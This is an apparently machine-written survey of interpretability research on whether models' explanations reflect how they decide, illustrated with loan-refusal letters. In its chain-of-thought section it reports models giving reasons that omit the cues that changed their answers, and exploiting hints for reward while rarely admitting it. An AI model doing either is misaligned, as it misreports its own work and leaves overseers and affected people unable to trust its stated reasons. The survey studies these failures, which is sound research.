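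One task was to close quoted text in Python, which accepts single or double quotation marks but requires the same kind at both ends. The circuit for this task has nine connections. An early layer contains one neuron that is active at any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the network uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. Programmers would describe the task in almost the same terms. Deleting everything outside the circuits left performance on the tasks intact, while deleting only the circuits severely damaged it, so these concepts pass the check that the "carry the one" state failed.

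Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the text so far. This average becomes diluted as the text gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the model would close too few brackets in a long nested list, and it did. They also caused an error by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment. The explanation therefore predicted errors in new cases, as Geiger and colleagues think a good explanation should. Ordinary models of similar ability also made the dilution error, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way, though their workings are harder to read.

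Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. For a fixed number of weights, making a model sparser also made it worse at predicting code. Rudin's claim that a readable model need not be less accurate was about tables with meaningful columns, and it does not seem to hold here.

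The evidence for readability also has gaps. People can't always understand a small circuit, and the researchers worked through only three by hand, which took about a day each. They chose circuits that looked simple. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other functions. The researchers had not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

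A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), looked at single weights instead of whole circuits. It tested a sparse model of code, a sparse and an ordinary model of simple stories, and Pythia-70m, another ordinary model. In the sparse models, a substantial fraction of the remaining weights could be explained individually, far more than in the ordinary models. This matters because one weight can belong to many circuits and do something different in each, whereas an explanation of the weight itself would not depend on which task a researcher had picked.

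Sparse training makes a network more likely to form separate concepts but does not determine which ones. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a more direct approach, in which researchers choose a high-level model and train the network so that its internal structure implements it. A bank could train its network on the swaps themselves, adjusting it whenever a swapped-in repayment record failed to change the score as predicted. Concept bottleneck models also build chosen concepts into a network. Any such method requires the bank to know in advance which concepts it wants.

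The number of connections in a network and what researchers train it to do with its hidden states seem to matter more for explanation than whether it is a transformer or a state-space model. But researchers have compared few designs, and almost all of the networks were small.

### Could people understand every network that generalizes?

Some researchers expect to find understandable concepts in ordinary networks too, provided the networks do well on new cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalize. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that trying to reverse-engineer networks would be hopeless if the principle were false.

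Ayonrinde and Jaburi base their argument on the link between understanding and compression. Someone who knows the equation of a pendulum doesn't need a list of its past positions, because they can use the equation to reproduce the list and predict later positions. Similarly, a network that does well on borrowers it has never encountered must have learned some regularity, since a list of past borrowers would not be enough. Its internal workings therefore contain structure that a shorter description could in principle express. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a demanding standard for this description, requiring it to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs.

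The step from "compressible" to "understandable by people" is the weak one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves note that a compressed computer file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. A network might also rely on a regularity whose shortest description still runs to thousands of interacting conditions. Gao and colleagues write that more capable language models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

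A single incomprehensible network would refute the conjecture, but it is hard to establish that a network is incomprehensible. Researchers may fail to understand it only because they used the wrong method. They usually can't prove it by calculation either, because no general procedure can find the shortest description of an arbitrary program. A defender could also reply that the part they can't understand is not what makes the network generalize. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that networks sometimes memorize answers or rely on collections of faulty shortcuts, and the conjecture does not cover those cases.

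To test the conjecture, researchers would have to decide beforehand what counts as generalizing, for example accuracy on borrowers from later years and other regions. They could then give people the best available explanation of a network that meets this standard and ask them to predict its decisions in unfamiliar cases, including its mistakes. The bracket-counting circuit would pass this test, and the grandmasters' second set of puzzles was a similar one. There would be strong evidence against the conjecture if many networks generalized well but, after long and varied efforts, no explanation short enough for a person to use allowed people to predict what the networks did.

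## Do language models report what actually drove their answers?

Even when a network uses the concept of late payments to make a decision, its written explanation may come from a different process. Researchers can test this in a language model by adding something that changes its answer and seeing whether the model mentions it.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Many language models write out reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps look like a record of how the model decided. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether they are by adding misleading cues to difficult reasoning questions. In some prompts a supposed expert suggested an answer, and in others the position of the answers in the worked examples followed a pattern. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that the cues systematically influenced the models' answers but never appeared in their stated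 reasoning. The cues played the same role as the postcode in our second scorer.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues measured how often reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought, acknowledge what influenced their answers. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice exam questions, such as a user's opinion or hidden data that gave away the answer, and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it. Rewarding models for correct answers raised the rates a little, but the improvement soon leveled off. When models learned to exploit hints to earn rewards, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

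Newer models vary widely in how often they acknowledge hints. Young gave the same kinds of hint to 12 openly available reasoning models, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Across all 12, the rate was only 53.9 percent when the hint was a user's opinion. These figures depend partly on the scoring, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

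A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning traces but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. Young concludes that the models recognize a hint's influence and then suppress it. The search can't establish that, because a model may mention a hint only to dismiss it, and a short final answer leaves out many things. Even so, a refused applicant would normally see only the final answer.

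Bowen Baker and colleagues have argued that an incomplete chain of thought can still be useful to someone watching for dangerous behavior, because it often contains signs of that behavior. A refusal letter has to meet a stricter standard, because it must give the main reason for the refusal.

Such a letter is also closer to an explanation requested after the decision. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) studied such explanations in four small models. Each question came with the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", and X was always wrong. In the three main models, this sentence raised the rate of choosing X by 64 to 68 percentage points, from about 22 percent without it. The models then had to explain why they had chosen X. In three of the four, at most 1.8 percent of the explanations attributed the answer to the expert.

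The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, mentioned the expert in 6.4 percent of its explanations, but mostly when it had not followed the expert's suggestion. The rate was 16.7 percent in those cases and 3.1 percent when it had followed the suggestion. The explanations stopped after 48 tokens (words or parts of words), and a few broke off just before naming the expert, so longer ones might have mentioned the expert somewhat more often.

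### How a model adds 36 and 59

A model can also misdescribe its method when nobody has planted a cue. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The network used two routes at the same time. One estimated the total at roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ends in 5. Together these results give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

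When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, then add the tens. The network did not use this method, although the steps are a good justification for the answer, since anyone can follow them and arrive at 95.

The model probably learned to add separately from learning to describe addition. It learned to add by adjusting its weights until it predicted the right digits, and it learned to describe addition from people's descriptions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) lists errors about how a model calculates among the common failures of self-report. A loan model could have the same problem, because it would learn to predict defaults from the bank's files and learn what refusal letters contain from other lenders' letters.

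### Why a true report may prove little

Suppose a bank's language model correctly writes that it refused our applicant because of her late payments. The model may have learned from the bank's published policy that the bank refuses people who pay late, and it may give this reason in every letter. Or it may have picked the most likely reason from the application form, as any outsider could. Either way, the letter would give the same reason even if the model started deciding by postcode.

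Lindsey therefore sets four conditions for introspection:

- Accuracy: the report is true.
- Grounding: the report depends on the internal state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is right, but only because its training included that fact.
- Internality: the model has not worked out its state by reading its own earlier output.
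- Metacognitive representation: the model registers the state as its own before reporting it. Suppose researchers stimulate units that make a model produce the word "love". If they ask what it is thinking about, it may begin with the stock phrase "I am thinking about" and then produce the word they triggered. This would not count.

Another approach is to compare the model with an outsider. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You know you are hungry without observing yourself, while other people have to infer it from your face or what you say. Philosophers call this advantage privileged access.

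Some apparent cases of introspection fail this comparison. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan reported that a model, after writing a sentence, could identify its own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks words. But a different model can infer the temperature from the same prompt and sentence, and self-reflection gives the first model no advantage. Siyuan Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's answers matched the probabilities it assigned to the sentences no better than other models' answers did.

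Felix Binder and colleagues had more success when they trained one model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations and a second to predict the first model's behavior from records of it. The first model still predicted its own behavior better than the second did, so its advantage did not come from information that both models received in training.

The model may have done this by internally computing how it would respond and then reporting a feature of that response. Singh and colleagues accept that this would be privileged access, but they do not count it as introspection, because the model would only be running its ordinary process again. This might still be enough for a refusal letter. If a model could correctly determine that it would have approved our applicant without the late payments, it could give her a useful reason.

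Information in the prompt can also be mistaken for information about internal states. For example, if certain units in a loan model are active whenever a form lists late payments, anyone who reads the form can predict when those units are active. Li Ji-An and colleagues gave a model short descriptions of people's conduct, each labeled according to the activations it produced in the model. The model then predicted the labels of new descriptions fairly well, which suggested that it could monitor its own activations. But Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the words alone, as they entered the network's first layer, and these predicted the labels at least as well. When the researchers made the labels depend on a pattern in the activations unrelated to the text's meaning, the model did little better than always guessing the most common label.

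Singh and colleagues attribute Qwen's advantage over Llama in explaining Qwen's workings to the format of Qwen's activations. They add that using activations is not the same as introspecting. A model also uses its activations to judge whether a film review is positive, which is not usually called introspection.

### Inserting a concept

Lindsey's own experiments avoid the problem of clues in the prompt. To find the activations for a word such as "bread", he recorded them as a model prepared to answer "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words:

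v = activations for "bread" − average activations for other words

He then added a multiple of v to the model's activations at one layer while it responded to a different prompt. In that prompt, he told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what the thought was about.

A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, reported an injected thought and named the right concept. The model also had to report the injected thought before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best injection layer and strength.

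The controls rule out several simpler explanations. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models reported one. Injections did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree does not explain its reports. Opus 4.1 also reported injections at a similar rate, 18 percent, when a new prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It was therefore not reporting injections only to bring up a concept that the injection had made it more likely to mention.

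Learned facts or guesses don't explain the model's correct reports here, because the prompt is the same whichever concept Lindsey injects. Someone who read only the prompt could not identify the concept, and neither could a model that relied on general facts about itself.

The ability is unreliable, though. In one failed trial, where the injected concept was "ocean", the model replied that it detected no injected thought and then added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested any awareness of the concept. He also warns that the models may have made up other details, such as how an injection felt.

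Another of his experiments comes closer to testing whether a model can report the reason for a decision. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation. In the next turn, the model described the word as an accident. If he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intentional. It therefore seems to have used those earlier activations to judge whether it had meant to write the word. But the same injection also made the model defend a word it never chose, much as people in choice-blindness experiments defended a photograph they hadn't chosen.

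Singh and colleagues question what the models detect in such tests. Every trial in Lindsey's main experiment was either normal or injected, so a model could succeed by detecting that something was odd, without detecting that the oddity came from its activations. Singh's team added trials in which they changed only the prompt, inserting a line that told the model it was obsessed with a certain concept. They could not test the version of Claude that Lindsey had used, but they reproduced his basic result with Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B. Both models also reported injections in the trials where only the prompt had changed. When the models could also answer that the prompt had been manipulated, Llama performed close to chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

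Singh and colleagues add that even a perfect detector might not be introspecting. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. Its reports would be accurate and depend on the internal state, yet nothing in the program would represent that state as its own. Lindsey acknowledges that he has only indirect evidence on this point. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies his four conditions to a similar task and also offers only indirect evidence.

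A lender could leave that question open if the detector led to true letters. A bigger problem for the lender would be that models often can't identify what they have detected. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argue that models notice an anomaly but can't reliably name the injected concept, and often give common words instead. A letter has to name the right factor, so knowing only that something influenced the decision would not help.

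Injections are also artificial, so a model might detect them without being able to report states that arise in ordinary use. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that network components that help report injected signals were moderately useful for reporting natural ones. The paper leaves open whether models have privileged access to their own internal states without special training.

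### Information that does not reach the words

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (August 2026), Ferrara proposed a stricter standard for such tests. A model's reports should be compared with its reports in sham trials, where nobody has changed anything, because a model that always reports a change would otherwise get a perfect score. They should also be compared with its reports after random changes that disturb the output just as much, and with the answers of an unaltered copy of the model that reads only the visible text.

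Ferrara applied this standard to eight openly available models with up to 15 billion parameters, altering their activations and then asking them whether anything had changed. None did better than chance. In the largest set of trials, which covered two models and 11,216 pairs of real and sham changes, the AUC for telling real from sham was about 0.5007, while guessing would score 0.5.

The activations did contain the missing information. A simple classifier that used them distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones with 95.8 percent accuracy in one model and 75 percent in the other. It made no errors on the test cases when it used activations from deeper layers, closer to the point where the model produces words. In a related test, a specially trained version of one of the models correctly identified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs. Ferrara concludes that the failure occurs between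 the internal state and the words. If so, a bank might learn more by reading a model's activations than by asking it for its reasons.

This does not show that larger models would fail too. All eight models were smaller than the Llama and Qwen models that detected injections in Singh and colleagues' experiments, and Ferrara's changes did not correspond to a concept that a model could name. Some models often gave no usable answer. One of the two main models answered "no change" on essentially every trial, but it stated lower confidence when Ferrara had altered it, so its confidence carried some information that its answers left out. Ferrara could properly match the random changes for only one model.

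### Decisions and reports with a shared cause

If a report is true because of the state it describes, the decision and the report should rely on some of the same internal parts. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for this overlap in Qwen3-32B, comparing two stages of its training. As in Plunkett's earlier work, the model learned from examples to choose for fictional characters with random preferences. They never trained it to describe those preferences.

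| Correlation | After 1,000 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights and weights used in choices | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Weights used in choices and stated weights | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The model could decide well long before it could report how it decided. Smaller Qwen models also learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9, but their reports did not become accurate. A model can therefore make good decisions without being able to report accurately how it made them, even when it has all the words it needs.

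One possible reason is where the network stores what it has learned. A network processes its input one layer at a time, so information that appears only in a late layer may come too late for the parts that put it into words. Atkinson and colleagues removed the trained adjustments layer by layer and found that the accurate version relied on layers five or six places earlier than the inaccurate one did. They then trained the smaller Qwen3-14B but allowed only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers to change. This made its self-reports markedly more accurate than when later layers could change too, even though the training examples were the same.

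They next tried to tell accurate self-reporters from inaccurate ones without reading their reports. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, with both members of a pair learning the same new character's preferences. One was attached to the early version of the model and reported poorly, and the other was attached to the later version and reported well. Both made good choices. For each adapter, the researchers estimated how much the choices depended on each of its parts, which gave a list of numbers a. They made a similar list b for the self-reports and compared the two:

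similarity = a · b / (|a| × |b|)

If an adapter had only three parts, with a = (4, 3, 0) and b = (3, 4, 0), the similarity would be 24/25 = 0.96, because choices and reports both depend on the first two parts. With b = (0, 0, 5), the similarity would be zero. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate adapters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

The researchers checked these estimates by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and testing the adapter on the other. The accurate adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of their full effect.

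This is better evidence than accuracy alone, because it suggests that the same stored information shapes both the choices and the reports. Because the preferences were random, the model also couldn't have guessed them from common sense. However, an outsider who could run the model many times could estimate its preference weights from its choices, as the researchers did. The model might also store a fact such as "Prometheus dislikes noise" and use it both to choose a hotel for Prometheus and to describe his preferences. Its report would then come from the same fact that drove the choice, but it would describe a standing preference rather than how the model reached a particular decision.

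The scores of the two groups overlap, so the test can't certify an individual model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate adapter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but come from a separate source. All the accurate adapters were attached to the later version of the model, which may explain some of the difference in scores.

### Looking for the expert's influence

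Eftekharizadeh looked for a shared cause in a harder case, the supposed expert whose suggestions the small models followed but rarely mentioned. An explanation that leaves out the expert could still depend on the expert's suggestion inside the network. The paper argues that evidence for such a link should count only to the extent that it exceeds a control:

specific effect = effect of the intervention − effect of the matched control

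The control should resemble the intervention as closely as possible but carry no information about which option the expert named.

In one test, Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run in which a model had answered into the run in which it explained the answer. This changed the probabilities of the explanation's next word by 0.194 on the paper's scale. Activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option changed them by 0.189. Nearly all the effect therefore came from inserting any activations of this kind, so it doesn't prove that the explanation used the cause of the decision.

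Another test used a direction in the activations that revealed, with high accuracy, which option the expert had named. Changing the activations along this direction had almost no effect on the explanation in two of the three main models. In the third, it had a clear effect, larger than that of a random direction of similar shape. Eftekharizadeh then repeated the procedure with the expert's choices shuffled, so that the new direction could not represent them. The new direction still reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect, while the standard requires this share to be reliably below half.

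A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the standard on one measure, but in that case the intervention and its control had changed the activations by different amounts. Changing the option the expert named also changed whether the expert agreed with the model's answer, so the change in agreement might have caused the effect. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the experiments don't establish that the explanations use the cue, but don't rule it out either, because a network could use the cue by a route these tests missed.

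## How human-like does the architecture have to be?

Explaining a decision, as in a refusal letter, may require only a few features of the human mind. Four plausible candidates are a layer of domain concepts that every decision passes through, a record of what each decision used, a shared memory whose contents the system can put into words, and a monitor of the system's own processing, like Sloman's meta-management. If a system with only one or two of these can explain its decisions, its architecture doesn't need to be any more human-like for that purpose.

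### Deciding through named concepts

Chen and colleagues' credit model combines named inputs into named subscales. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, applied a similar idea to photographs, whose pixels have no useful names. Their networks work in two stages:

c = g(x)

y = f(c)

The first stage, g, turns an image x into scores c for concepts people have chosen. The second stage, f, computes the answer y from those scores alone, whereas a network given concept detectors after training can reach its answer without using those concepts.

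Training requires examples labeled with the concepts as well as the answer. One method adjusts both stages together to minimize

error in the answers + λ × error in the concepts

Koh's team tested the approach on knee X-rays, with concepts such as bone spurs, and on photographs of birds, with concepts such as wing color. The typical error in grading arthritis was about 0.42 grades, slightly lower than an ordinary network's 0.44. The jointly trained bird model identified about 80 percent of the birds correctly, compared with about 83 percent for an ordinary network.

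People can also correct a concept by hand and rerun the second stage. When the researchers supplied the true values of two clinical signs, as a radiologist might, the error on the X-rays fell to about 0.3.

A bank could train a first stage to read raw transactions and output our two marks, L and S, then use the credit-record scorer as the second stage. Our applicant would score 50. If she proved that the late payments were the bank's mistake, a clerk could set L to 0, and her score would rise to 90. A simple program could write her letter from the concept scores and the deductions. This system explains its decisions in lending terms, even though it has no memory, no plans and no view of itself.

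### When a concept score carries something else

A concept score is usually a number between 0 and 1, and it can carry information about things other than the concept it is named after. Suppose the first stage gives late payers in our postcode a score of 0.99 and late payers elsewhere 0.95. Both scores correctly indicate late payments. But if the second stage refuses only people who score above 0.97, a late payer's address determines whether they are refused, while the letter still cites late payments.

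Researchers call this leakage. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues described it in 2021 in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Joint training makes leakage more likely whenever the chosen concepts leave out something that would help predict the answer. One remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the second stage, so that 0.99 and 0.95 both become 1. The model then loses any accuracy it gained from leakage.

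Rounding doesn't ensure that the first stage detects the right thing. Everyone in the bank's files who lives in that postcode has paid late, so the first stage could treat the address as proof of late payment. A new resident with a perfect record would then get a letter about late payments that never happened. She could at least see the error and have it corrected, and the correction would change her score, which it wouldn't do with the postcode scorer.

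*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to language models. Its models sorted texts into categories about as accurately as ordinary ones. Writing text is harder because no list of concepts covers everything a sentence needs, so the version that writes has a second channel, with no named concepts, beside the concept layer. Training discourages this channel from carrying information about the named concepts. That would help keep "late payments" out of the second channel, but not the postcode if nobody had listed it. Steerling-8B, a language model that Guide Labs released in 2026, also combines concepts that people named with concepts it formed in training and an unnamed remainder.

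### Looking for a workspace in a language model

All these models need people to choose at least some of the concepts in advance. Drawing on global workspace theory, Bengio hoped that a network with a small shared store might form its own concepts. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the theory in 1988, describing the brain as many specialized processes that work in parallel, mostly outside awareness, and share information through a limited workspace. Speech is one of these processes, so people can report what the workspace contains. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later linked the workspace to neurons with long connections across the brain.

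*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looks for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models, chiefly Claude Sonnet 4.5. It starts from what the model can report. Its method, the Jacobian lens, finds activation patterns that make the model more likely to produce a given word, immediately or later in the text.

Let h be the activations at one layer and one position in a text. The researchers calculated how a tiny change in h would alter the final layer's activations at that position and at each later one. The table of these effects is a Jacobian. They averaged it over positions and over 1,000 texts to get a single table J for each layer, then applied it as follows:

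lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here norm rescales the numbers. W, the model's own last step, scores every word or part of a word in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words.

The averaging matters because a pattern can have different effects in different texts. A pattern that represents late payments may make "refusal" more likely in a text about a loan decision and "fee" more likely in a text about penalties. But if it makes "late" more likely in many kinds of text, its average effect will be larger on "late" than on either of those words.

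The lens gives each word in the vocabulary a direction in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that combine only a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. At any layer, it accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. It behaves like a workspace only in the middle layers, from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the network. In earlier layers, the lens's word lists are mostly noise, and in later layers they mostly predict the next word.

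### Five tests

The researchers tested five properties of what psychologists call conscious access, the availability of information for report and reasoning. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

The first property is report. They asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "Soccer" appeared prominently in the lens. They then measured how much of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions the activations contained. When they swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged, the model answered "Rugby".

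The second is control. The researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting. It copied the sentence, and "orange" appeared in the lens. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared in the lens at one depth and "seven" at a later one. When they told it to ignore a concept, the concept appeared less often than when they told it to think about it, but more often than when they gave no instruction.

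Next they tested reasoning with questions such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" The word "spider" appeared in the lens, but not in the question or the answer. Swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions like this, such swaps produced the intended answer in 70 percent of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

A workspace should also let many processes use the same content. The same kind of swap, this time of "France" for "China", changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling their strength raised that to 101. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap.

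These exchanges don't show whether the same concept would have worked just as well if it were stored outside the J-space. To test this, the researchers used separate methods to identify the activations for a concept, then split them into a part inside the J-space and a remainder.

| What the researchers exchanged | Naming task: new item in the top five answers | Two-step questions: new answer ranked first |
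|---|---|---|
| The lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | about 0% | 6% |

The part inside the J-space made up only 6 or 7 percent of the concept's variation in the naming task and roughly 10 to 15 percent in the two-step questions. So a small part of the representation produced most of the effect, and the rest acted mostly by changing the J-space in later layers.

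The fifth property is selectivity. Most of the brain's processing does not go through the workspace. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish.

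Another test used line length. A model that continues a passage with fixed line breaks has to track how many characters it has written. While it did so, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model can therefore use information without holding it in the form it uses for reports, and a question can bring that information into the J-space.

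### What the model could do without it

The researchers blocked the J-space by removing the ten most active lens directions at every position in a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to produce, so that the removal would not simply stop it from producing text.

The model still wrote fluently. It could judge whether a text was positive or negative, answer multiple-choice questions and pull facts out of a passage about as well as before. But its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero when Gurnee and colleagues blocked the widest range of layers. Its summaries, translations and sonnets were also worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. It did much better on school mathematics problems when it could write out its working than when it had to answer directly. The researchers suggest that writing down the steps partly replaces the J-space.

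This division matters for lending. A bank's model might refuse an applicant by quickly classifying her file, much as it sorts texts into positive and negative. That classification could run without the J-space, but writing a letter that gives the reasons would probably need it. A model with a workspace could therefore explain a decision through a different process from the one that made it, though no experiment has tested this on loan decisions.

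### Records and monitors

A record of what a decision used does not have to resemble human memory. XPLAIN kept a complete record of how it had written its program, and Debrief stored situations precisely enough to rerun them. Language models have something similar, because their attention mechanism can retrieve activations from any earlier position in a conversation. Human working memory has no such lossless store, as Gurnee and colleagues note. If a model writes a letter in the same conversation as the decision, many of the activations behind the decision are still available. However, each layer can retrieve only what earlier layers produced, which fits Atkinson and colleagues' finding that accurate self-reports relied on earlier layers.

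The evidence for a monitor is weaker. Gurnee and colleagues told models not to think about a named thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying a sentence, but the thing appeared in the lens anyway. In a model trained as an assistant, words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93 percent of trials, and "damn" in 82 percent. In the base model, which had learned only to predict text, the figures were 17 and 30 percent. None of these words appeared when the models were told to think about the thing. The researchers suggest that the model was registering its own failure, but acknowledge that the instruction alone might have produced the words.

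In another experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then started its answer with the option it had not preferred and let it continue. "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, more so than when they made the model begin with a factual error. Yet the model went on to argue for that option in 88 percent of cases. After factual errors and similar mistakes, it argued for the wrong answer only 3 percent of the time. Even if "BUT" comes from a monitor that detects a conflict, the model's stated reasons can leave the conflict out.

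### How far the likeness goes

Anthropic invited comments on the study, including from two of the scientists whose theory inspired it. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They see close parallels in how the J-space supports reports, holds a small share of the model's information and feeds many other processes. They also point to the division between deliberate reasoning and automatic work.

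They also found the likeness incomplete in other ways. In people, information enters the workspace by "ignition", a sudden, all-or-nothing jump in brain activity about a quarter of a second after a stimulus. In their first draft, they objected that the study had not shown anything like this. Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model blends of two country names, such as one 60 percent of the way from the first name to the second. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, while the middle layers settled sharply on one country.

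Capacity was another concern, since 25 active words is far more than the three or four items people can usually hold in mind. But many of those words are aspects of one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at any time across all the workspace layers, and only one or two in any single layer.

Transformers still differ from brains in some ways. The brain sustains a thought by passing signals in loops, while a transformer passes information through its layers once for each word it produces. Dehaene and Naccache think that the sequence of layers, and the text the model writes and then reads back, may partly make up for the lack of loops. They also note that the J-space shares its units with everything else in the network, whereas they expect the brain to have specialized workspace neurons. The model has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations,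 so its sense of self is probably very different from a person's.

A refusal letter may not need any of these missing features. Dehaene and Naccache's most relevant comparison for explanation is about the limits of introspection. People can introspect on slow, step-by-step thought but often invent accounts of their other thinking, and Dehaene and Naccache suspect that the J-space has the same limits. They cite the experiment in which a Claude model misdescribed how it had added two numbers.

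Anthropic published their comments with two others in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In one, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long separate three claims:

- Some of the model's representations are available for report and reasoning.
- These representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects.
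- The stream is a global workspace in the full sense, which connects specialized modules and broadcasts to all of them.

Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for the first claim and only suggestive evidence for the second. The lens selects patterns for their influence on later words, so that influence is less surprising, and each pattern might act by a separate route. The study offers some evidence that the patterns share machinery. Disabling the 1 percent of attention heads that were best at copying J-space content between positions cut the rate at which the model reported an injected concept from 54 to 9 percent, while disabling random heads did not reduce it. Butlin and colleagues still want to see heads that carry J-space content more completely and accurately. On the third claim, Gurnee and colleagues themselves write that they have no evidence of clearly separate modules.

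The first claim may be enough for explanation. If the system can use "late payments" both to make the decision and to write the letter, the applicant is no worse off when other concepts get into the letter in a different way.

### A partial replication

Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how language models work, wrote the other commentary. He and two junior researchers repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model. He reports that the core claims held up, but some effects were weaker. Swapping concepts in the naming task had a small effect in the expected direction, instructions to think about something worked moderately well, and the boundaries between groups of layers were less clear.

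The two-step questions were more of a problem. Nanda suggests that a model might not reason in steps when asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne. It might combine a general "Frenchness" with a direction for capital cities and arrive at Paris at once. Replacing "France" with another country would then work only because "France" and "Paris" have much in common. In Claude, replacing the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than replacing the answer, which suggests that the model used the country before working out the capital. In Qwen, replacing the answer worked better throughout. Nanda suspects that his questions were unsuitable and is still convinced that models store intermediate results in some shared form, partly because of Claude's results on arithmetic and rhyme.

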